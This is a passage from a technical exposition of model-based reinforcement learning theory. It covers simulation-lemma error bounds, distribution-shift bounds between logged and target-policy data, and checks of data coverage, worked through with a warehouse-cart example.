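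### Three ways to average the error

The same argument works with the two environments exchanged. If we follow an imagined run and score it with the real value function, we get the version in the lecture notes *Approximate Planning*, which averages the error over the states and actions that the policy visits inside the model. A worst-case version replaces this average with the largest error at any state-action pair. If the $L_1$ error is at most $\varepsilon$ at every pair and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap is at most $\gamma\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma)^2)$.

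| Error averaged over | Value function in the exact identity | Data needed to estimate the error |
|---|---|---|
| The target policy's occupancy in the real environment | The model's | Real runs of the target policy |
| The target policy's occupancy in the model | The real one | Simulated runs, then real transitions from the same state-action pairs |
| No average: largest error at any pair | None | Many real transitions from every pair |

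The first version suits real trials, because at every step an engineer can compare the model's average of $\hat V$ over predicted next states with $\hat V$ at the state that actually followed. The discounted sum of these differences is an unbiased estimate of the gap. The engineer can also measure the policy's return directly from the same trials, so the comparison is mainly useful for finding where the model is wrong. Logged data from another policy instead give an average over the training distribution, and converting it to the new policy's distribution requires the coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between the two occupancies.

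Simulating the target policy takes very little compute, but the second version also requires putting the real cart into the imagined states and recording what happens. Some of those states may not exist. The average can also omit large parts of the warehouse. If the model wrongly predicts that the cart stalls at the foot of the ramp, the simulated cart never reaches the aisles beyond. The identity still holds because the real value function accounts for what the cart would earn in those aisles, but we don't know that function.

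Guaranteeing the worst-case form requires control over the environment. With finitely many states and actions, *Approximate Planning* assumes that the learner can request a next state from any state-action pair. By this argument, planning to within $\epsilon$ of the best return then takes on the order of $|\mathcal S|\ln(|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|/\delta)/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$ requests for every pair. The factor $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$ alone is $10^8$ at $\gamma=0.99$. The worst-case form gives no useful guarantee for the faulty cart model, because the model's $L_1$ error on the ramp is 2, the largest possible, however rarely the cart goes there.

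The error bound grows quadratically with the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ when error is measured in units of reward, but linearly when it is measured as a share of the largest possible return, $V_{\max}$, because $V_{\max}$ itself grows like $1/(1-\gamma)$. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the growth quadratic and gives this as the reason some methods keep imagined rollouts below 10 steps. Jiang calls it linear.

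### The tightest worst-case bound

At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the worst-case form allows a gap of 495 in a return that cannot exceed 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the excess to the usual recursive proof, which lets the model misplace a further share of probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all there is. They track instead how much the real and simulated state distributions still overlap. Each step preserves at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon/2$ of the overlap, so at least $(1-\varepsilon/2)^t$ remains after $t$ steps. With known rewards between 0 and 1, this leads to

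$$|\hat V(s)-V(s)|\le\frac1{1-\gamma}-\frac1{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)} .$$

The limit falls from 495 to 83 for $\varepsilon=0.1$, but only from 4.95 to 4.72 for $\varepsilon=0.001$, so the improvement matters mostly when errors are large or the horizon is long.

Lobel and Parr give an example that attains this bound exactly, so no better bound is possible under the same assumptions. One state gives a reward of 1 at every step, another gives 0, and the true process never leaves its current state. The model is correct except that it moves from the rewarding state to the other with probability $\varepsilon/2$ per step. This error has the same effect on the predicted return as lowering the discount factor from $\gamma$ to $\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)$.

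The result assumes an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, so substituting an average error for $\varepsilon$ can give a false guarantee. Suppose the first step of a run leads to the paying state in reality but to the other state in the model, and the model is perfect from then on. The real return from the second step onwards is 99, and the model predicts 0. The first step has a weight of 0.01 in the discounted occupancy, so the average $L_1$ error is 0.02. With $\varepsilon=0.02$, the formula would give a bound below 50 on the gap. The averaged lemma, with the factors $\gamma$ and $1/2$ included, gives exactly 99.

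### When training minimises a distance

Model-based methods have a reputation for errors that compound, but in the lemma errors only add up. Jiang attributes this discrepancy to practitioners usually minimising a different one-step error from the one in the lemma. The theory assumes a probability distribution fitted by maximum likelihood, which limits the total variation error. Many deep-learning methods instead predict a single next state and minimise its squared distance from the recorded one.

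A predicted state can be close to the true state even when the total variation distance between their distributions is large. If the dynamics are deterministic and the model puts the cart one millimetre from where it ends up, the total variation distance is 1, because the two states are different points. If the dynamics are random, minimising squared error makes the model predict the mean, which may be a state that never occurs. For example, if a braking cart stops nine times in ten and otherwise slides three metres, the model predicts a slide of 30 centimetres. Jiang cites earlier work by Talvitie, who found that models trained on raw pixels easily generate configurations that the real system can never produce, after which their errors build up badly.

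The distance between the predicted and true states can also grow much faster than linearly. Let $L$ be the largest factor by which one step of the dynamics can stretch the distance between two states. If the one-step error is at most $\varepsilon$ and $L>1$, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this distance can grow to order $\varepsilon L^H/(L-1)$ after $H$ steps. With an error of one millimetre per step, the distance could reach about 45 metres after 50 steps if $L=1.2$, but would stay below one centimetre if $L=0.9$.

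Experiments have found both kinds of behaviour. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared world models in isolated physical tasks. The error of one model, MoSim, started low and grew exponentially with rollout length, while the errors of three others changed less. In a task with a spinning object the error fell, probably because the object came to rest and was then easy to predict. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) replayed recorded robot actions in several models and found that one baseline's predictions were severely corrupted by step 100. Yet longer imagined rollouts in the paper's own model produced better policies over the range it tested, perhaps because more of them reached a success that could be rewarded. The survey *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that several remedies help with compounding errors but none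 removes them.

Smooth values make a small distance sufficient. Suppose that real and modelled dynamics are deterministic, written $f$ and $\hat f$, and that $\hat V$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. The difference inside the identity is then at most $K\|\hat f(s,a)-f(s,a)\|$, and so

$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\le\frac{\gamma K}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi_\gamma}\big[\|\hat f(s,a)-f(s,a)\|\big].$$

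If the cart's predicted return changes by at most $K=2$ per metre, an average error of one centimetre puts the predicted return off by at most about 2 out of 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. Near the edge of a loading dock, where a one-centimetre difference can make the cart fall, $K$ is enormous and the bound is useless. For random dynamics, Jiang replaces the distance between points with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

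The stretching of distances has not gone away. It now affects $K$, since a value function is steep where small differences between states grow into large ones. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) makes this explicit for deterministic dynamics, with a bound on the gap that contains the factor

$$\frac{L_r(1+L_\pi)}{1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)} ,$$

where $L_r$, $L_\pi$ and $L_f$ limit how sharply the reward, the policy and the dynamics respond to their inputs. The bound requires $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)<1$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the dynamics and the policy's reactions may together stretch distances by only about 1% per step. Jiang's condition is easier to check, because it concerns the value function in the learned model, which the learner can inspect. It holds in linear control with quadratic costs, where squared error is also the maximum-likelihood loss if the noise is Gaussian.

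### Predicting rewards over several steps

Another way to avoid predicting every detail of the next state is to train on rewards alone. The learner starts the model from a recorded state, feeds it the recorded actions, and compares the model's predicted rewards over several steps with the recorded ones. Researchers call this the MuZero loss, after a system that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning in a learned model. Jiang gives two examples in which this loss fails.

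The first has random dynamics and needs only two steps. The first action leads to state A or state C with equal probability. In A, the action "left" gives a reward of 1 and "right" gives 0. In C, the rewards are swapped. A wrong model predicts a third state, B, where both actions give 1/2. When actions are chosen at random, the wrong model's reward prediction is always off by 1/2, so its average squared error is 1/4. The true model samples A or C independently of what really happened, so its prediction is off by 1 half the time and its average squared error is 1/2. Training therefore selects the wrong model, however much data there is. A policy that goes left in A and right in C has a return of 1 in reality and 1/2 in the wrong model.

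Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, attribute the fault to an extra term in the loss, the variance of the model's own sampled predictions. They subtract an estimate of this variance, which requires at least two samples from the model. In Jiang's example, the correction would lower the true model's loss to 1/4, the same as the wrong model's. The loss still would not identify the true model, because it is computed on actions fixed in advance rather than on a policy that reacts to the state. Voelcker and colleagues also prove that training with the multi-step loss can produce wrong values for individual states even when the stochastic model is perfect, and they recommend learning the values with a separate loss.

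Deterministic dynamics remove the variance, but the amount of data becomes a problem. In Jiang's second example, an agent chooses left or right at each of $H$ steps. The real environment has a single state per step, whatever the agent does, and gives a reward of 1 if the last action is left and 0 if it is right. The wrong model's state records the whole sequence of actions, and its predicted rewards are the same except that it predicts 100 if the agent goes right at every step. The data are collected by choosing actions at random.

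The data cover state-action pairs very well, since the policy that always goes right visits each pair at most twice as often as the data do. But the two models predict different rewards only for the all-right sequence, which has probability $2^{-H}$ in each episode. For $H=50$, the chance that even a billion episodes would include this sequence is less than one in a million. If the data don't include it, a model that predicts a return of 100 for this policy has the same reward loss as the true model, which predicts 0.

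Maximum likelihood on single transitions would rule out the wrong model, because after a first move to the right the model predicts a state that records this move, and the real environment never produces that state. In the simulation lemma, the same fault appears as a large one-step error under the target policy. Jiang accepts as reasonable the objection that the data miss nearly all of the states the wrong model can generate, but notes that a model with its own internal state could store the history while the data cover every real state. He also suggests measuring coverage by the policy's occupancy in the learned model. The example has no coverage by that measure, since from the second step onwards the simulated policy is in states that never occur in the data.

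## What it costs to move a bound to another distribution

The simulation lemma uses the model's average error over the target policy's occupancy distribution, $d^\pi$, but a uniform convergence bound limits the average error over the training distribution, $\rho$. Several inequalities bound the first average in terms of the second. They require different facts about the distributions and can give very different bounds for the same model. To separate this problem from that of choosing a policy, we assume the target policy is fixed before any data is collected.

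Since the dynamics stay the same, a model $h$ has the same expected loss $e_h(s,a)$ at a state-action pair whichever policy reaches it. Both errors are therefore averages of one function:

$$L_\rho(h)=\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,e_h(s,a),\qquad L_{d^\pi}(h)=\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,e_h(s,a).$$

Statisticians would call this policy-induced shift a *covariate shift*.

### Adding a distance or multiplying by a ratio

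The difference between the two averages is the sum of $(d^\pi-\rho)\,e_h$ over all pairs. The loss lies between 0 and 1, so this sum is largest when the loss is 1 wherever the target policy goes more often than the data do, and 0 everywhere else. It then equals the total variation distance, and so

$$L_{d^\pi}(h)\le L_\rho(h)+\|d^\pi-\rho\|_{\mathrm{TV}} .$$

For the cart, the distance is $0.1-0.0001=0.0999$, so the bound for the model that treats the ramp as level floor is 0.1, which equals the model's true error under the new policy. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) and *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) state this bound with the $L_1$ distance, which is twice as large, so their versions give about 0.2.

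The alternative is to write the target average as a weighted average over the training distribution. With the *density ratio* $w(s,a)=d^\pi(s,a)/\rho(s,a)$,

$$L_{d^\pi}(h)=\mathbb E_\rho[w\,e_h]\le C\,L_\rho(h),\qquad C=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\rho(s,a)} .$$

$C$ is the *coverage coefficient*, also called the concentrability coefficient. The cart's ratio is 1,000 on the ramp and about 0.9 elsewhere, so $C=1{,}000$ and the bound is again 0.1. The two bounds agree because the faulty model, which is wrong everywhere on the ramp and nowhere else, is the worst case for both.

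The two bounds differ for other models. For example, a model that is wrong on only 1% of ramp steps has a logged error of one in a million. Multiplying by 1,000 gives 0.001, its true error under the new policy. Adding the distance still gives about 0.1, because the total variation bound allows for a model that fails wherever the new policy goes more often than the logged data does, even when the logged error is too small for that.

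The coefficient can also overstate the cost, since it depends on the single worst pair. A compromise uses the second moment of the ratio, $M_2=\mathbb E_\rho[w^2]$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and because $e_h^2\le e_h$,

$$L_{d^\pi}(h)=\mathbb E_\rho[w\,e_h]\le\sqrt{M_2\,L_\rho(h)} .$$

$M_2$ is also the average ratio under the target policy, so it never exceeds $C$. For the cart it is $0.1\times1{,}000+0.9\times0.9$, or about 101. The table compares the three bounds at three levels of logged error. The first level, 0.0018, is the guaranteed upper limit on error for a model that is chosen from a class of a million using 10,000 independent transitions and makes no mistakes on them.

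| Bound on the error under the new policy | Logged error 0.0018 | Logged error 0.0001 | Logged error 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the total variation distance | 0.102 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Multiply by the coverage coefficient | 1.8 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| Use the second moment | 0.43 | 0.100 | 0.010 |

Multiplying a logged error of 0.0018 by 1,000 gives a bound of 1.8, which is uninformative because no error can exceed 1. The ordinary uniform bound is even looser, since its margin alone grows from 0.031 to 31. The total variation bound is the tightest when data are scarce, but it never falls below 0.0999. The multiplied bound reaches 0.1 after about 184,000 transitions without a training mistake, and it then keeps shrinking in inverse proportion to the number of transitions.

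This difference carries over to returns. Suppose each episode has at most one delivery and the logged error is one in a million. Multiplying by the coefficient limits the error in the predicted number of deliveries to $50\times0.001=0.05$. Adding the distance instead still gives a limit of 5, which is useless because the number of deliveries can't exceed 1.

If the logging policy never crossed the ramp, $C$ and $M_2$ would be infinite and only the total variation bound would still apply. $C$ can also be infinite when the data look adequate. Suppose the logged carts' stopping positions are normally distributed around a mark, and the new policy's have the same spread but a mean one standard deviation further on. The density ratio grows without limit in one tail, so $C=\infty$, but $M_2$ is only about 2.7.

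### Reweighting the logged data

The bounds above use only the total amount of logged error, so they have to assume that the mistakes fall in the worst places. The records show where the mistakes actually fell. *Importance weighting* uses this information by multiplying each recorded loss by the density ratio:

$$\hat L_w(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(s_i,a_i)\,\ell(h;s_i,a_i,s_i').$$

The weighted estimate has mean exactly $L_{d^\pi}(h)$. A model that errs on 1% of level-floor steps and is perfect on the ramp has a logged error of about 0.01. Multiplying that error by the coefficient gives 10, whereas the weighted estimate has the correct mean, 0.009.

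The price is a noisier estimate. A weighted loss can be as large as $C$, so Hoeffding's inequality now allows a margin of 16 for a single model and 10,000 cart transitions. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, obtain a better result by using the variance of the weighted losses as well as their range. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in a finite class satisfies

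$$L_{d^\pi}(h)\le\hat L_w(h)+\frac{2C\ln(|\mathcal H|/\delta)}{3n}+\sqrt{\frac{2M_2\ln(|\mathcal H|/\delta)}{n}} .$$

For a million models and $\delta=0.01$, the last two terms are about 1.2 and 0.6. Reducing their sum to 0.1 would take roughly 590,000 transitions.

A common summary of the loss is the *effective sample size*, $n/M_2$. By this measure, 10,000 logged cart transitions are equivalent to about 99 from the new policy, but this overstates how precisely the log estimates the faulty model's error. A sample of 99 transitions from the new policy would contain about ten ramp transitions, while the log is expected to contain one, with a weight of 1,000. The weighted error of the faulty model is therefore 0 if the log contains no ramp transitions, which happens 37% of the time, 0.1 if it contains one, and 0.2 if it contains two. The standard deviation of the estimate is 0.1, and nine transitions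 from the new policy would give the same precision. The figure of 99 is higher because it compares limits on the variance over all possible losses, while the losses of interest here occur only on the heavily weighted steps.

Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If the class includes a model that is always wrong and the sample is large enough relative to the weights, then with some fixed positive probability at least one model's weighted error differs from its true error by $\sqrt{(M_2-1)/(4n)}$ or more. For the cart at slightly above 10,000 transitions, this difference is about 0.05. A better proof would therefore not remove the dependence on the second moment, because it comes from the method itself.

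Their experiments show how abruptly the method can fail. They trained linear classifiers on points from two Gaussian clusters and tested them on clusters with a different layout and spread. When the training clusters were 0.75 times as wide as the test clusters, the error fell fairly quickly with more data, but when they were only 0.3 times as wide, it stayed near 50% even after 5,000 points. The theoretical threshold is a width ratio of about 0.71, below which $M_2$ is infinite for such distributions.

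Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2025) point out that heavy-tailed weights rule out any guarantee stronger than a polynomial one, such as Chebyshev's inequality. The margin therefore grows much faster with the size of the model class. Going from one model to a million roughly doubled the margin under Hoeffding's inequality, but multiplies it by 1,000 under Chebyshev's inequality with a union bound. Engineers often cap the weights to avoid heavy tails, but this introduces a bias. With a cap of 100, the weighted estimate for the faulty cart model would average 0.01 instead of 0.1.

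Weighting can also change which model training selects, which matters when no model in the class is right everywhere. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example that works with the following numbers. Training inputs are spread evenly over an interval, and the target uses only the last 1% of it. The correct label is 0 on the 2% just before the target region and 1 everywhere else, but each model in the class predicts 1 up to some point and 0 after it. The model with the lowest training error switches to 0 at the start of that 2%, so it is wrong on only 1% of the training inputs but on all of the target inputs. Weighted training instead selects a model that always predicts 1, which is never wrong on the target.

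They then reverse the target labels but leave the training data unchanged, which makes the weighted model always wrong on the target and the unweighted model always right. In a world model, this reversal would mean that the dynamics had changed, so the safety of weighting depends on the assumption that the dynamics stay the same.

### Ratios for single steps and for whole trajectories

To weight a logged transition, we need to know how often the target policy would visit that state and action. This depends on the unknown dynamics. An older approach avoids the difficulty by weighting whole trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities, and the transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio:

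$$\frac{\Pr(\tau\mid\pi)}{\Pr(\tau\mid\pi_{\log})}=\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\log}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\log}$ is the logging policy. Everything on the right is known if the logging policy's action probabilities are on record. But the product can become enormous. If the new policy takes some action 1.1 times as often as the logging policy in every state, the ratio over 50 steps can reach 117. In Jiang's example of an agent that always goes right, the ratio is $2^{50}$ for the trajectory but at most 2 for any state-action pair.

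The state-action ratio is smaller because, at a given step, it is the mean of the trajectory ratios up to that step over all logged runs that pass through the state-action pair. A mean cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, and averaging cannot increase the second moment. For the ramp, the two ratios can be equal because the entire ratio comes from a single choice at a junction, which the logging policy makes once in 1,000 episodes and the new policy always makes.

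Total variation also accumulates over steps. Suppose the two policies' action probabilities differ by 0.01 in total variation in every state. If both runs use the same random numbers, they choose the same action with probability 0.99 as long as they have agreed so far, so they agree for all 50 steps with probability at least $0.99^{50}\approx0.605$. The distributions over trajectories can therefore differ by up to 0.39 in total variation.

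This limit is attainable. If the logging policy never sounds a cart's horn and the new policy sounds it with probability 1% at each step, then 39% of the new trajectories contain an event that no logged trajectory does. The horn doesn't affect where the cart goes, so the occupancy distributions differ by only 0.01. The distribution-shift term would therefore be 0.01 in a bound on single-step predictions and 0.39 in a bound on whole trajectories. If the rare action were instead a turn into a part of the building that the logged carts never entered, the occupancy distributions would differ by about 0.22, because the cart would still be there on every later step.

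The total difference between two trajectory distributions depends on more than the size of the difference at each step. Changing a choice from 50–50 to 51–49 in every state also moves the action probabilities by 0.01, but the trajectory distributions differ by at most about 0.07. This is because both policies can produce every trajectory, and the ratio of the probabilities they give it changes slowly with each step.

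*Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Liu, Gottesman and colleagues, 2018) applies such a correction to learned models of the environment. Trajectory weights work particularly badly for a deterministic target policy, because a run counts only while every recorded action matches the policy's. If logged actions match nine times in ten, only about one 50-step run in 194 matches throughout. The paper's bound also keeps only the matching runs, but it gives them all the same weight at a given step, which is one over the overall probability of having matched so far. This weight varies less than one based on a product of separate action probabilities. To account for the simplification, the bound adds a term that measures how much the states differ between runs whose next action matches and runs whose next action does not. Liu and colleagues then train the model, including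 its internal representation of states, to keep both terms small. This substantially reduced the error of the value estimates in a standard benchmark and a simulator of HIV treatment. They acknowledge that few matching runs may remain at late steps, and reweighting cannot replace the lost runs.

### Distances that depend on the model class

Total variation takes the largest difference over all events, including events that have nothing to do with the models' mistakes. If one policy keeps to the left of an aisle and the other to the right, the distance can be 1 even though every candidate model treats both sides alike. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues replace it with a distance that considers only the places where two models in the class disagree:

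$$d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(\rho,d^\pi)=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\Big|\Pr_{\rho}[h\ne h']-\Pr_{d^\pi}[h\ne h']\Big| .$$

They prove their result for yes-or-no labels, but the argument carries over to deterministic models scored as right or wrong. Let $h^*$ be the model with the lowest combined error on the two distributions, and call that combined error $\lambda$. Whenever $h$ is wrong under the target policy, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two models disagree. They disagree about as often on the training distribution as under the target policy, with a difference of at most half the distance. On the training distribution, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives

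$$L_{d^\pi}(h)\le L_\rho(h)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(\rho,d^\pi)+\lambda .$$

Suppose a class of physics models has one unknown constant, and changing that constant changes the prediction at every state-action pair. Any two models then disagree everywhere under both policies, so the distance is zero. If the class contains the true dynamics, $\lambda$ is also zero and the bound carries over to the new policy unchanged.

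Now suppose that every model in this class treats the ramp as level floor. The distance is still zero, but even the best model is wrong on the ramp, so the joint error is $\lambda=0.0001+0.1$. The effect of the shift now appears in $\lambda$ rather than in the distance, and logged data provide almost no information about $\lambda$. When someone reports a small class-dependent distance, it is therefore worth asking about the joint error.

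The discrepancy of Mansour and colleagues extends the distance to other losses. It is the largest change, between the two distributions, in the average loss of one model measured against another. For right-or-wrong losses it equals half the distance above, and it also works for a loss such as the number of metres between two predicted positions. Writing $h_\rho^*$ and $h_\pi^*$ for the best models on the two distributions, and $L_\rho(h,h')$ for the average loss between two models, their bound is

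$$L_{d^\pi}(h)\le L_{d^\pi}(h_\pi^*)+L_\rho(h,h_\rho^*)+\mathrm{disc}(\rho,d^\pi)+L_\rho(h_\rho^*,h_\pi^*).$$

The loss has to be symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, which excludes squared distance. The newer bound helps most when no model in the class is good. If the class contains one model, the newer bound is that model's error under the target policy plus the discrepancy, and the earlier bound is larger by twice the model's training error. If one model is best on both distributions, the triangle inequality ensures that the newer bound is never larger than the earlier one. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also reports that the newer bound can be tighter in plausible cases. For the cart, the training error is so small that the gain is negligible, 0.1 against 0.1002.

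Class-dependent distances can also be easier to estimate. No finite sample gives an accurate estimate of the total variation distance between arbitrary distributions, but if the class has a finite VC dimension, unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$. This is useful in the setting these distances were designed for, such as adapting a spam filter to a new user, whose unlabelled emails are easy to collect. It helps much less with a world model, because an unlabelled sample would consist of state-action pairs from real runs of the target policy, and anyone who records those runs also gets the next states, which are the labels. The estimate can also be imprecise even with many samples. With a VC dimension of 10 and 10,000 pairs from each distribution, the statistical margin in the bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues is about 0.57.

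Some sharper versions of the discrepancy consider only models that already have low error. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) notes that learners cannot estimate these local discrepancies in standard domain adaptation, which has no labelled target data, so algorithms cannot use the resulting bounds.

### When small training error implies small target error

A fixed distance in a bound suggests that the target error stops improving at some point. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, argue that this is often too pessimistic, and that the useful question is how fast the target error falls as the training error does. Let $\mathcal E_\rho(h)$ and $\mathcal E_{d^\pi}(h)$ be the model's errors in excess of the best model in the class on each distribution. A number $\kappa>0$ is a *transfer exponent* if, for some constant $c$, every model in the class satisfies

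$$\mathcal E_{d^\pi}(h)\le\big(c\,\mathcal E_\rho(h)\big)^{1/\kappa}.$$

When the class contains the true dynamics and these are deterministic, excess error equals error. The coverage bound is then the case $\kappa=1$ with $c=C$, and the second-moment bound is $\kappa=2$ with $c=M_2$. But a class can have a finite exponent even when both ratio bounds are infinite.

In a variant of one of their examples, a model has to learn where a ramp begins, and its only possible mistake is to place the edge $t$ metres too far along, with $t$ at most 1. The new policy spreads its visits evenly over the metre past the true edge, so the model's error under that policy is $t$. The logged visits thin out towards the true edge, with density $2x$ at distance $x$ from it, so the logged error is $t^2$. The density ratio is unbounded near the edge, its second moment is infinite, and the total variation distance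 is 0.25. Yet the logged error is just the square of the target error, which gives an exponent of 2, so a logged error of 0.0001 means a target error of exactly 0.01.

When noise is low, $n$ training points reduce the training error to about $1/n$ and the target error to about $n^{-1/\kappa}$. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) therefore treats $n^{1/\kappa}$ as an effective sample size. At $\kappa=2$, ignoring constants, 10,000 logged transitions are as useful as 100 from the target policy. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove a matching lower bound over all problems with a given exponent and noise level. Over that class, no learner with both kinds of data can improve on the better of the two datasets used alone by more than a constant factor.

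The exponent depends on the direction of the move, like the density ratio and unlike a symmetric distance. Moving a bound from the new policy's data to the old policy's can be easier than the reverse, for example when the new policy visits the edge more evenly. The exponent can be below 1 when the training data concentrate on the places that are hard to get right.

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024), in *Help Me Help You*, replace the exponent with a curve, the *weak modulus* $\delta(\varepsilon)$, which is the largest excess target error of any model whose excess training error is at most $\varepsilon$. By definition, no bound that depends on training error alone can be tighter. For a class of cart models that may be wrong at any combination of many state-action pairs, the curve rises 1,000 times as fast as $\varepsilon$ until $\varepsilon=0.0001$, where it reaches 0.1, and 0.9 times as fast after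 that. The coverage bound matches the curve up to that point and exceeds it afterwards, while the total variation bound matches it only at that point.

They also refine the earlier conclusion that one dataset may as well be ignored. This conclusion holds whenever the loss and the model class are both convex, as in linear regression. It can fail when some models rely on a *spurious feature*, one that predicts well in the training data but poorly elsewhere. A little target data may rule out those models, and the large training set then identifies a good one among the rest. Their *strong modulus* describes this combined effect. It is the largest target error among models that do nearly as well as possible on the target and, among those, nearly as well as possible on the training distribution.

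### What no method can guarantee

These upper bounds all assume something about the distributions or the class. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove that such assumptions are still needed when the dynamics are unchanged. Their learner receives any quantity of labelled training data and unlabelled target inputs, and each input has the same correct label under both distributions. Also assuming a small class-dependent distance does not guarantee low target error, and neither does assuming a small joint error $\lambda$ instead. In each case, for any learner there is a problem on which its target error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. The bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues shows that the two assumptions together are enough.

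The proof for a small distance can be restated for the warehouse. Suppose the logged carts stop only at odd centimetre marks along an aisle and never slip, while the new policy stops only at even marks. Carts slip at every even mark in one possible warehouse and never slip in another, but the logged data are identical in both. Each model in the class predicts that carts slip up to some point in the aisle and not beyond it. Two such models disagree on a stretch of aisle, and any stretch contains nearly equal shares of the odd and even marks, so the distance between the logged and new distributions is tiny. Yet whatever the learner predicts at the even marks, its errors in the two warehouses sum to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more.

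The coverage coefficient is infinite here. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note that the same difficulty would arise if the missing points had a very small probability instead of zero. The coefficient would then be finite but too large to give a useful bound.

Good coverage can also be insufficient, depending on what the learner models. Many offline methods learn no dynamics, only a value function $Q^*(s,a)$, the best expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, settle a conjecture by Chen and Jiang about these methods. They construct environments with $S$ states and two actions in which the coverage coefficient is at most 16 for every policy, and the learner knows that the correct value function is one of two candidates. Any algorithm that uses fewer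 than about $S^{1/3}$ samples still loses a constant fraction of the largest possible return in some of these environments.

The agent makes one decision that matters, between an action that leads to a known reward and an action that leads to a random member of a hidden subset of intermediate states. Each state in the subset leads to a good final state with probability $\alpha$. The data also include intermediate states outside the subset, which no policy can reach and which lead to a different final state with probability $\beta$. In one family of environments, half of the intermediate states belong to the subset, with $\alpha=1/4$ and $\beta=3/4$. In the other, a quarter do, with $\alpha=\beta=1/2$.

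The first action is better in the first family and the second action in the second, yet the final states appear in the data equally often in both. The good state follows an intermediate state with probability $\tfrac12\times\tfrac14$ or $\tfrac14\times\tfrac12$, which is 1/8 either way. To tell the families apart, the learner has to see the same intermediate state more than once, which rarely happens when there are enough states. The learner could have determined $\alpha$ directly from data on reachable states alone, so the extra coverage makes the families hard to distinguish. Foster and colleagues prove a similar result for data from actual policies, where the number of samples must grow either polynomially with the number of states or exponentially with the coverage coefficient or the effective horizon. Both constructions need random dynamics. In a deterministic warehouse, coverage and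 a realisable value function are enough.

A realisable class of world models avoids this barrier, because realisability says much more about a model of the dynamics than about a value function. Combining the maximum-likelihood bound, the second moment and the simulation lemma gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\le\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2M_2\ln(|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{n}},$$

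where $M_2$ now refers to the target policy's discounted occupancy. The number of states doesn't appear. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) observes that earlier guarantees which did without coverage of every candidate policy relied on a realisable model class or on stronger conditions on the value functions. For one fixed policy, only that policy's own ratio matters.

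The difficulty in Foster and colleagues' construction reappears in the size of the model class. Two value functions suffice for all their environments, but a model class needs a separate candidate for every hidden subset. With 1,000 intermediate states, there are about $10^{299}$ subsets of half of them, so $\ln|\mathcal P|$ is about 690, compared with 0.7 for the two value functions, and it grows in proportion to the number of states. Even with only a million models, limiting the error in return to 10 takes about 3.7 billion transitions at the cart's $M_2$ of 101, compared with 36 million when the data come from the target policy itself.

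## Measuring coverage and testing on the policy to be used

The bounds that relate a model's error on logged data to its error under a new policy require a density ratio or a distance between distributions. An engineer with a real warehouse has only samples, and can use them either to judge how well the logged data cover the new policy or to measure the model's error under that policy directly. The available checks range from comparing one measured quantity at a time to running the new policy and scoring the model's predictions. A policy can pass all the checks that take less effort even when the model is badly wrong under it.

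### Checking one factor at a time

The simplest check compares the new policy's values with the logged ones separately for each factor, such as position, speed or steering angle. The new values can come from a few trial runs or, less reliably, from simulated ones. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, a benchmark that gives world models new goals in familiar environments, used three versions of this check:

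- The range check requires at least 99% of the new values to lie between the smallest and largest training values.
- The Mahalanobis check measures each value's distance from the training mean, scaled by the spread and correlations of the training data. At least 95% of the new values must be closer than the 99th percentile of the training values.
- The density check places a small bump on every training point and adds the bumps up, which gives a *kernel density estimate*. At least 95% of the new values must have a higher density than the lowest 1% of training points.

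If logged carts used the aisles on both sides of the ramp, the ramp's coordinates pass the range check even if no logged cart drove on the ramp. The density check would probably flag the new policy, which spends 10% of its steps on the ramp. But a policy that spent 4% of its steps there could pass, because the check allows 5%. The model that treats the ramp as level floor would then have an error of 0.04, 400 times its logged error.

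All these checks miss unfamiliar combinations. The logged carts may have passed the loading dock thousands of times and accelerated thousands of times without ever accelerating at the dock.

### Checking combinations of state and action

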